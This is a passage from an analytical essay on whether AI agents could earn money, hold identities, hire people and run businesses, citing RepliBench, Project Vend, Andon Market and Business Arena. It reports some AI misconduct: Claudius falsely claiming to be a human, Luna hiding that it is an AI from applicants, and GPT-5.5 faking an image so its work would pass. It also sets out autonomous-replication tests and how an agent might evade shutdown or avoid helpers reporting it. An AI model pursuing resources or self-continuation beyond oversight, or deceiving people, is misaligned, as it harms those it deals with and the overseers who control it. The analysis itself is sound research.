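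He wrote this before large language models, and their success with recorded text supports much of his argument. But a shift log doesn't show what would have happened under a roster the supervisor didn't choose, whereas a chess program can play out moves the grandmaster didn't make. Sotala accepts that an AI system can't simulate people as exactly as it can simulate chess, and he suggests testing its predictions against recordings of people online. Those recordings would teach it a lot about people in general but little about the 40 people on the night shift.

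A better learner could probably do most of its practice on records and use real shifts only to test what can't be learned from them. Each test would still take as long as the change takes to affect the warehouse. If a roster change takes six months to affect how many people resign, and the agent has to make five changes, each depending on the last result, it needs two and a half years. More copies of the agent could try more rosters in each round, and a better learner might need fewer rounds, but each round would still take six months.

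## Money, legal identity and hired people

An agent that translates business letters well for small firms still needs a way to get paid, somewhere to keep the money, a way to pay for computing, and an identity that customers and suppliers will accept. If some customers want printed copies delivered by hand, it also needs someone to print and deliver them. A human freelancer has most of these before she starts, but an agent normally gets each of them through a person or a company.

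| What the agent needs | Who normally supplies it | A partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Income | An account holder whom customers or a marketplace can pay | Payment in cryptocurrency |
| Somewhere to keep money | A person or registered company with a bank account | A cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with its secret key controls |
| A way to pay | A named cardholder | Payment systems made for agents |
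| An accepted identity | A person with official documents, or a registered company | None that a bank accepts; a wallet key is enough for some sellers |
| Physical work | Staff with a legal employer | Platforms where agents can hire people |

Banks ask for a passport or similar document, and card networks want a registered business with a tax number. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) concludes that everything an agent does in the economy depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Xu adds that a shell company doesn't remove this dependence, because it still relies on human directors or beneficiaries.

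### Tests of getting money and computing power

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with *RepliBench*, which divides autonomous replication into 20 groups of tasks, some of them about obtaining resources. In these resource tasks, which used simulated services where possible, agents had to open an account with a company that rents out computers, make cryptocurrency payments, persuade simulated people to give them money, and pass an identity check of the kind banks use. They handled the computer rental and cryptocurrency well and had some success at persuasion, but failed the identity check completely. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers", though it expected later models to do much better on the identity check.

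The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a score of 50% requires only

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.067.$$

An agent that succeeds one time in fifteen can therefore reach 50%. A real company might block an applicant long before the tenth attempt.

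Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These rates cover other parts of replication as well as getting money. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified, and considered agents unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

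An agent's average score across tasks can rise while it still fails one essential task. For an agent that needs a bank account, that task is passing the identity check. Because the check is a deliberate safeguard, banks can strengthen it as models improve, but a person with a passport can get around it by opening the account for the agent. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) warns that agents could soon become able to replicate, either by improving in the remaining areas or "with human assistance".

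### An agent without a sponsor

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes what an agent would need in order to operate without such a person. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time supervision, gets and spends enough resources to keep running, survives the loss of any one host, and changes its methods when conditions change.

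The paper divides the path to this into four levels. Agents at the first level use tools at a sponsor's expense. Agents at the second cover their own costs but depend on a particular host or account, so whoever controls it can stop them, however much money they have. Agents at the third can replace a lost host, and those at the fourth can also adapt.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue $\mathbb{E}[R]$ covers its costs:

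$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}.$$

An agent's costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. The paper cites one builder who reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites an AI system with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour. Since $200 a week is $1.19 an hour, an agent with both that income and running cost would just about break even. But the two figures come from different systems, and one week's revenue is a poor guide to the next week's. The blog money also came through a platform, which presumably paid it to a person.

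Breaking even may not be enough to stay in business, either. Say the translation agent charges $4 a letter, spends 50 cents on each attempt, and gets paid only if the customer accepts the result. It breaks even when customers accept one letter in eight. A marketplace would probably remove a translator with that record, and the agent would lose its customers.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* acknowledges that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Agents have done badly on complete freelance projects, and their early mistakes carry through long jobs. When agents revise their own methods, they can break things that used to work. The field lacks good tests that count revenue and costs together. Some agents, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that also runs a social media account, hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. But most of these agents depend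 on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a platform can cut off that income by changing its rules.

The paper answers sceptics by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. The first point is fair, since most human businesses are narrow too. The second holds only if the agent has savings, because it must pay for its rented computers even in unprofitable months. The paper also argues that central control by governments and platforms would affect how common such agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably right, but how common they are matters a great deal, and a handful of agents that barely cover their costs would have little money for anything else.

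### Payments made for agents

A payment system has to establish who authorised a payment, which is difficult when a program makes the purchase. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites two newer systems, AP2 and x402, as examples of how machines could pay without a human involved each time. With Google's AP2, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy, so that the seller and the card company can check a purchase against it. With x402, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays before it gets the page or service, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, typically one dollar).

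AP2 helps an agent acting for a human customer, because the mandate can be traced to that customer. A wallet that pays through x402 needs no name, so an agent with money could in principle use one on its own. Some companies that sell access to AI models and computers already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could pay some of its main bills this way. It couldn't pay a landlord who wants a bank transfer, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally check their customers' identity.

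Xu also argues that blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, suit very small payments. Card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, while an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, which would make the fee 300 times the price. However, an agent that uses the same supplier every day can buy $20 of credit in advance, so small payments matter mainly for agents that buy only once from each of many sellers.

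Xu also proposes that agents replace courts with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. This works well when software can verify the work, such as when one agent proves to another that it has carried out a computation. It works much less well for the printed letter, because a program on a blockchain can't check whether the letter arrived, so somebody has to judge the courier's photograph.

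### How a company can stand in for an agent

An AI agent can't legally own anything, even the money in a wallet it controls. Only legal persons can own property, make contracts and go to court, and courts don't treat software as a legal person. When an AI system does harm, courts look to the people who developed, deployed or operated it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

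Like an AI agent, a company has no body, but it is a legal person. If somebody sets up a company for the translation business and gives the agent the company's logins, the company can own the money, agree prices and sue a customer who doesn't pay. The agent makes the decisions, but they take legal effect as the company's decisions.

Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an AI agent can't be one. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that many American states let people form a limited liability company (LLC) without disclosing its owners. They cite legal scholars who argue that software could control such a company under existing law. An anonymous LLC wouldn't be enough for the agent to open a bank account, though, since American banks have to identify their customers.

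Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the *algorithmic corporation* or *A-corp*. AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and a sale would take effect only once a public record listed the new owners. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action without the certificate would have no legal effect. The AI manager could give other agents limited permissions. In the translation business, one copy might be allowed to quote prices and another to spend up to $100 on computing, while only the manager could sign a yearly contract. A bank would check the permission and wouldn't need to know which copy it was dealing with.

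Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to solve two problems of identity. *Thin* identity means connecting an AI system's action to a responsible human, which the ownership record does. *Thick* identity means telling one AI agent from another, which is hard when agents copy themselves, merge and disappear within minutes. Arbel and colleagues expect self-interest to solve this second problem. They think AI managers that need money and computing power to reach their goals will give control only to agents that share those goals, and that A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. A court could then deter an A-corp by fining it, as it would any other company.

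This deterrence depends on the agent needing its money later. It should work on an agent that wants to run a translation business for years, but much less well on one that plans a single harmful act and has no use for the money afterwards. Limited liability also weakens deterrence for owners. If an A-corp with $5,000 causes $500,000 of damage, its owner may lose only the $5,000. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold the owners of ordinary companies liable in some cases, and they say they would accept tighter rules if experience showed the need. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which considers a limited legal personality for agents, would keep some liability on the people who enable or benefit from an agent, especially if they left out required safeguards.

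The proposal would make business easier only for agents with a human owner. If A-corps became common enough that sellers expected a certificate, agents without an owner might find it harder to trade than they do now.

### Platforms where agents hire people

An agent can hire people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents search for workers, post jobs and arrange payment through software. Info Data's *Chi sono i nuovi “braccianti” dell'IA (fra cui diversi italiani)?* (2026) found that most workers asked for $10 or $20, while a few experienced people asked for $200. The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

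Far fewer people have found work there. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. The jobs had room for 12,049 workers, mostly because a few wanted hundreds of people to do the same small task on social media. Mehta and Deshkumar report that requesters had filled about 0.8% of these places (another of their totals implies 2.4%). One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent in the proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

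It is hard to say how many of the employers are agents. Software posted 99 of the 303 jobs, but a person may have been directing it. Some accounts posted far faster than people usually type, and one had a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Another account, apparently an agent, requested delivery of a particular item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was an agent, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including nearly all of those that used software.

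*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers a larger set of listings from 31 May. Of 779 real tasks, 676 had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779, and just under half required physical action. Two rival sites had one listing between them. Little seems to have changed by October. In iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), which relays reporting by El País, the founder said that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs, and four registered workers said they had never got a job from an AI.

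Agents can reach a very large number of people who want work, but there is little sign yet that many agents are hiring them. This seems to be because few agents have both money and a reason to hire. Hiring could grow quickly if agents became better at running businesses, since the workers have already signed up.

An agent that hires people also has to check their work. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of tasks asked for a photograph as proof and 31% for something that identified the worker. A photograph may show that a courier delivered a letter, but it won't show whether a plumber tightened a joint properly. An agent that can't judge the work has to pay for a second opinion or accept the risk.

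Companies that sell AI assistants use people in much the same way, often without the customer seeing them. According to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which relays a CNBC report, the startups Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo pass tasks to human workers when their software can't do them reliably. One Dazzle customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table. The AI system confused the two and began working out whether the table top would fit the window, until a human worker noticed the mistake. Wajo's workers make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated systems out.

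### Persuading people to help

An agent with little money might persuade people to help for less, or for nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

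The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. A gap of 4.1 points remained, but it disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver while the other person is still paying attention.

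In the last experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Donations are better evidence about obtaining money than changes of opinion are, because donors give something up. But these donors were giving to a famous charity and had already agreed to take part in a study. An agent asking for money to pay for its own servers would have a much weaker case, and would first have to get strangers to read its messages. The AI's advantage may also shrink in a phone call, or with a letting agent who reads only the first two lines of an email.

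### Whether a willing helper is enough

One cooperative person can remove most of the legal obstacles by opening the bank account, registering the company and signing the lease, as Andon Labs did for its agents' shops. She may do this for a modest wage or because she likes the project, so an agent's lack of legal standing may seem unimportant.

On a small job, such as delivering a letter for $25, the worker doesn't need to know who is paying, and a platform that holds the money until the job is done protects both sides reasonably well. RentAHuman's terms still make the client, a person or a company, responsible for what the agent does and for paying the workers, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde*. But if the client can't be found, the terms are of little use to an unpaid worker.

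Keeping larger sums in a helper's account is riskier, because the money is legally hers. Suppose the agent pays her $w$ a month, and each month there is a chance $q$ that the arrangement ends even if she stays honest. She can then expect to earn about $w/q$ from staying honest, which is $10,000 at $500 a month and a 5% chance. If the account holds more than this, a purely selfish helper does better by keeping the money, and the agent can't sue her. Many people would be honest anyway, but an agent that hires strangers can't count on it. A wallet avoids the problem for money the agent can keep in cryptocurrency, but not for a lease deposit or a payroll.

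The agent could divide its money among 20 helpers, with less than $10,000 each. If it is doing something that the authorities would stop, each helper is another person who might report it. If each helper independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. An agent can lower the risk by telling each helper very little, which is easy with people who run errands and much harder with the person who signs the company's accounts.

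Being reported poses little risk to an agent running an honest translation business, so the agent may need only one decent helper. The agent is then roughly like a manager in a firm that the helper owns. The helper is liable for the firm's debts up to any legal limit and can close its account at any time.

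## How agents perform when given a business or a paid job

Even when a person supplies the bank account, the lease and the legal name, an agent still has to do work that somebody will pay for. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this using freelance projects and shops, some real and some simulated. Freelance projects are easier to judge because each one ends in finished work that a client would accept or reject.

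### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each consists of the brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The collection excludes physical work, teamwork, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

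The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues considered using detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94% of the time. But nearly all the work failed, so evaluators would often agree by chance. Two who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked everything the evaluators had accepted, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

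In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six in all. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and technical faults such as corrupt files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, for example, eight seconds long instead of eight minutes.

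By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best rate, at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

The test setup had improved as well. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that agents in the earliest runs had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Some of the sixfold rise therefore probably came from better tools. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both used the same setup. (Fable 5 had $150 to spend on each project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.)

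Fable 5 ranks first on the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but nobody seems to have published RLI scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a different test of professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, compared with 30.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models would probably do better on the RLI too, but the tests are too different to estimate by how much.

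Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score wouldn't mean agents could replace freelancers, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets all the information it needs at the start and hands in its work once, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client wants and revise the work after complaints. An employee also has to follow the company's policies and plans. If agents do score highly, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as has already happened in programming.

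### Why time horizons say little about messy work

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate by task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

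A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be left alone for two working days. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work. If its horizon is $h$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

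The same formula gives about a 61% chance of completing an RLI project of median length. Fable 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, completed 15.8% of the projects. The formula fails here because it assumes that longer tasks are harder. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people, agents did no worse on the long ones. Models can finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast video game.

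A time horizon is therefore a good summary of an agent's ability when tasks get harder as they get longer, as they do in much of programming. It is much less informative about running a shop, where the next problem may be a supplier who doesn't reply or a customer who is lying.

### Reliability over many decisions

Running a business takes hundreds of decisions, so errors add up even faster than over the twenty steps of the kitchen job. If any error ruins the result and nobody can repair one, the chances of getting 100 decisions right at 99% and 99.9% reliability are

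$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Now suppose the agent, or somebody checking its work, catches a share $c$ of the errors in time and corrects them. With reliability $p$ per decision, the chance that all $n$ decisions end up right is

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

At 99% reliability per step, catching half the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

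An AI checker may miss many of the errors, though. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic agent improved results, but when the Center built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. Clients would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the work that the judge passed. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a checker has to inspect the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still bad at using such programs.

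A shop can survive more mistakes than this arithmetic suggests, because most of them cost some money without ending the business. If 1,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of a $50 mistake, the shop loses about $500. The 37% figure is more relevant to decisions that could bankrupt the shop, such as signing a large contract.

The arithmetic also treats errors as random, but customers can cause them deliberately. Someone who discovers how to talk an agent into a discount can do it again the next day and tell a friend.

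### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

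For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and supplied better tools. The stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a web browser let it compare suppliers, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes and says it rediscovered that bureaucracy matters.

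Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this change was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash was poorly suited to checking Claudius's work because it ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, did better, perhaps because it had a separate job.

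Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared as the second phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic says the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and it is unclear whether the profits would have covered their wages. The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and employees were getting tired of asking for discounts.

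Some employees tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on another employee's claim about how people had voted.

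Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a friend would. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop in their newsroom, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that does reasonably well with honest customers can therefore still be unfit to serve the public.

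### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026 and serves the public. Andon Labs agreed to pay $270,000 in rent over the three-year lease, more than its agent, Luna, could have covered from a $100,000 budget.

Luna handled much of the setup competently. It found painters and other contractors through Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. It also interviewed job applicants, but didn't always mention that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna explained that it had no face.

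Luna's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for busy weekends, which it corrected after talking to the staff. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) also reports that price tags were missing and that Luna approached a job candidate in Afghanistan. Luna told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. The headline of SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) suggests discrimination, but with only three employees, a difference in pay could have many causes.

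Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that in August Luna decided to dismiss an employee. Andon Labs, the legal employer, had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, so a person presumably had to approve the dismissal.

The shop's early finances were poor. bzh.life reports a loss of about $13,000, while Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales. The loss equals the difference between those two figures. If it was calculated that way, it treats unsold stock as worthless, which makes the shop look worse than it was, and leaves out rent and wages, which makes it look much better.

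Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and two full-time workers at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost about $230 more. Rent and wages would use up nearly all of the $500, so the figure is plausible only if it means income after paying for the goods. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need sales of about $1,000 a day.

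The shop doesn't seem to have come close. When the local news site SFGate visited in September 2026, it found no customers and nothing useful for sale. The shop was also losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's summary. Having no customers five months after opening is a bad sign, though SFGate may have visited on a quiet day.

PYMNTS reported that business boomed at the Stockholm café, so it appears to have had more trade. Its agent, Mona, did not necessarily manage better than Luna. People buy coffee every day and candles only occasionally, and human baristas made what the café's customers came back for.

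### Novelty and business skill

Both businesses also attracted people who just wanted to see a business run by AI. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written as the shop's agent 13 days after opening, Luna acknowledged that people who came for the novelty would return only for quality. Luna also reported a book club, deals to sell local artists' work on consignment, and growing revenue. The revenue growth is weak evidence of success because a new shop starts with no sales. Consignment suits a shop with few customers because the shop pays the artist only after a sale.

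The sales figures are hard to interpret because mistakes can bring publicity that attracts customers. A manager who ordered the right number of candles might have sold less. The candle order and the dismissal both made the news, and Barmann admits that such coverage helps Andon Labs.

Sales to returning customers, or sales in weeks without press coverage, would be better evidence of business skill. Comparing Andon Market with a human-run shop on a similar street, with the same budget and as much publicity, would be better still. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so a loss alone doesn't show that Luna managed worse than a person would have.

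### Business Arena

A simulation avoids the publicity and lets researchers run the same shop many times. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on 15 models $80,000 each to run a simulated shop that sells to businesses abroad. The products, supplier prices and delivery times came from real listings on Alibaba, the Chinese marketplace whose staff led the work. Each agent had to choose stock, set prices, answer buyers and get the approvals needed to sell in each country. Overheads accumulated daily, while demand, tariffs and competitors' prices changed.

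Over ten runs per model, average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every run. A program that followed a strategy designed by human experts finished with $436,195. It used only information available to the agents, but its designers presumably understood the simulated market better than any shopkeeper understands a real one.

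The weaker agents failed in different ways. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its capital. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price for a product in every country, regardless of shipping and tariffs, and 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than they cost to supply. MiniMax's fines for trading without approvals averaged $51,750 against an average loss of about $59,000, so following the rules would have prevented most of the loss.

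Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer inquiries into sales, the best rate of any model, but did badly overall. Pan and colleagues also tested individual skills by running fixed strategies with and without each one. Choosing products based on evidence of demand added about $64,000 compared with the better of two careless strategies, whereas answering customers well added less than $6,000.

Some agents recovered from serious mistakes. By day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its old pricing program, sold off slow-moving goods, paused advertising and wrote a new program that protected its margins. The business carried on, but only because the shop could keep trading without cash, and a real landlord or supplier might not have waited to be paid.

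Business Arena leaves out some of what makes a real shop difficult to run. The agents worked through structured tools, so they never had to update a live website or deal with a messy inbox. All the runs in the main ranking used the same market conditions, and other models might do better in a different market.

### Failures of the model, the tools and the world

Researchers can look for the cause of a failure by changing one part of the setup and keeping the rest the same. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which completed 1.7% of the RLI projects when it worked through text commands and 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse. The difference may have come from the tools, from how well the model could use them, or from chance, since there were so few successes. Some standard design programs, such as Photoshop, didn't run on the test computers, and Brand and Burnham point out that agents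 had to use less capable substitutes.

Business Arena gave different models the same tools. In one comparison, two agents faced a sudden rise in American tariffs, and the results depended on how each responded. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, stopped selling to the United States, and later resumed on terms that made the buyer responsible for the tariff. It earned $2,136 on the resulting order. MiniMax M2.5 resumed sales without checking the new rate and lost $34 on its order.

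| What went wrong | Evidence about the cause | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold goods at a loss | Losses shrank once it could see its costs and had to check prices, but the model changed too | Tools and model |
| Claudius believed false claims | New tools and newer models didn't stop it | Model |
| Agents delivered amateurish design work | Results improved with better models and better software | Model and tools |
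| MiniMax M2.5 traded without approvals | Fable 5 had the same tools and incurred no fines | Model |
| Andon Market had too few customers | No similar shop with a human manager exists for comparison | The location, the choice of stock or both |
| Claudius couldn't restock its shelves | People had to do it throughout | The physical world |

Better software can fix many of the tool problems within months, as the RLI's changes did. The model problems may take longer. Helpfulness made Claudius easy to exploit, but reducing it could make a model less pleasant to use as an assistant, which developers don't want. A developer could train a separate model for shopkeeping, but Anthropic chose not to.

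Andon Market may eventually provide better evidence. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports Luna's claim that it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, but they plan to keep switching to the best available model throughout the three-year lease. If sales rise soon after a change of model, with the same staff and premises and no new burst of publicity, the old model was probably part of the problem. If several better models all fail to attract enough customers, the cause is more likely to be the rent, the location or weak demand for the shop's goods.

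## Experiments, automated laboratories and how far reasoning can replace trials

Andon Labs will need months of sales figures to learn whether the agent or the location is causing Andon Market's trouble. A better reasoner might find the cause from fewer months of figures, for example by comparing the shop with thousands of others. If a capable enough AI system could predict the results of experiments, the time they take would hardly be an obstacle.

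### Physics from a few pictures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that reasoning could learn a great deal from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Each star turns either bright or dim, which gives one bit. After a month and a half the bits form a grid of 256 rows, and then no more stars change for ten years.

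Scientists settle on two theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under fixed rules. When a second grid begins to arrive, its first 128 bits fit the picture theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, and the later ones look much as the scientists expect.

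Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of what they observe. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more likely. He accepts that one bit can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So $n$ bits can single out one of at most $2^n$ equally likely hypotheses. Picking one in a million takes at least 20 bits, and the first grid had over four million.

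The problem in the story is easier than most real ones. The signal has no noise, simple rules generate it, and the aliens want people to understand it. All of humanity also has ten years to think about each picture. People later take over the aliens' world partly by reading the aliens' physics papers, so they rely on experiments that others have done.

Observation also matters more in the story than the moral suggests. After ten years of thought, a planet of geniuses still had two possible theories, and it took about two minutes of new data to decide between them. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect, so more frames wouldn't decide between them. Einstein could check his theory immediately against old records of Mercury's orbit, which supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data often contain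 unused information. But astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test his prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight.

### Eclipses and clouds

Those astronomers knew years ahead when and where the eclipse would happen, but they couldn't predict that clouds would hide much of it on the island of Príncipe.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that even unlimited intelligence couldn't predict some things, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. The Moon's path is predictable because such errors stay small for a long time, but the weather is chaotic. After about ten days, they report, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

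Suppose the error in a forecast starts at $\delta_0$ and doubles every $d$ days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens after

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}\right)$$

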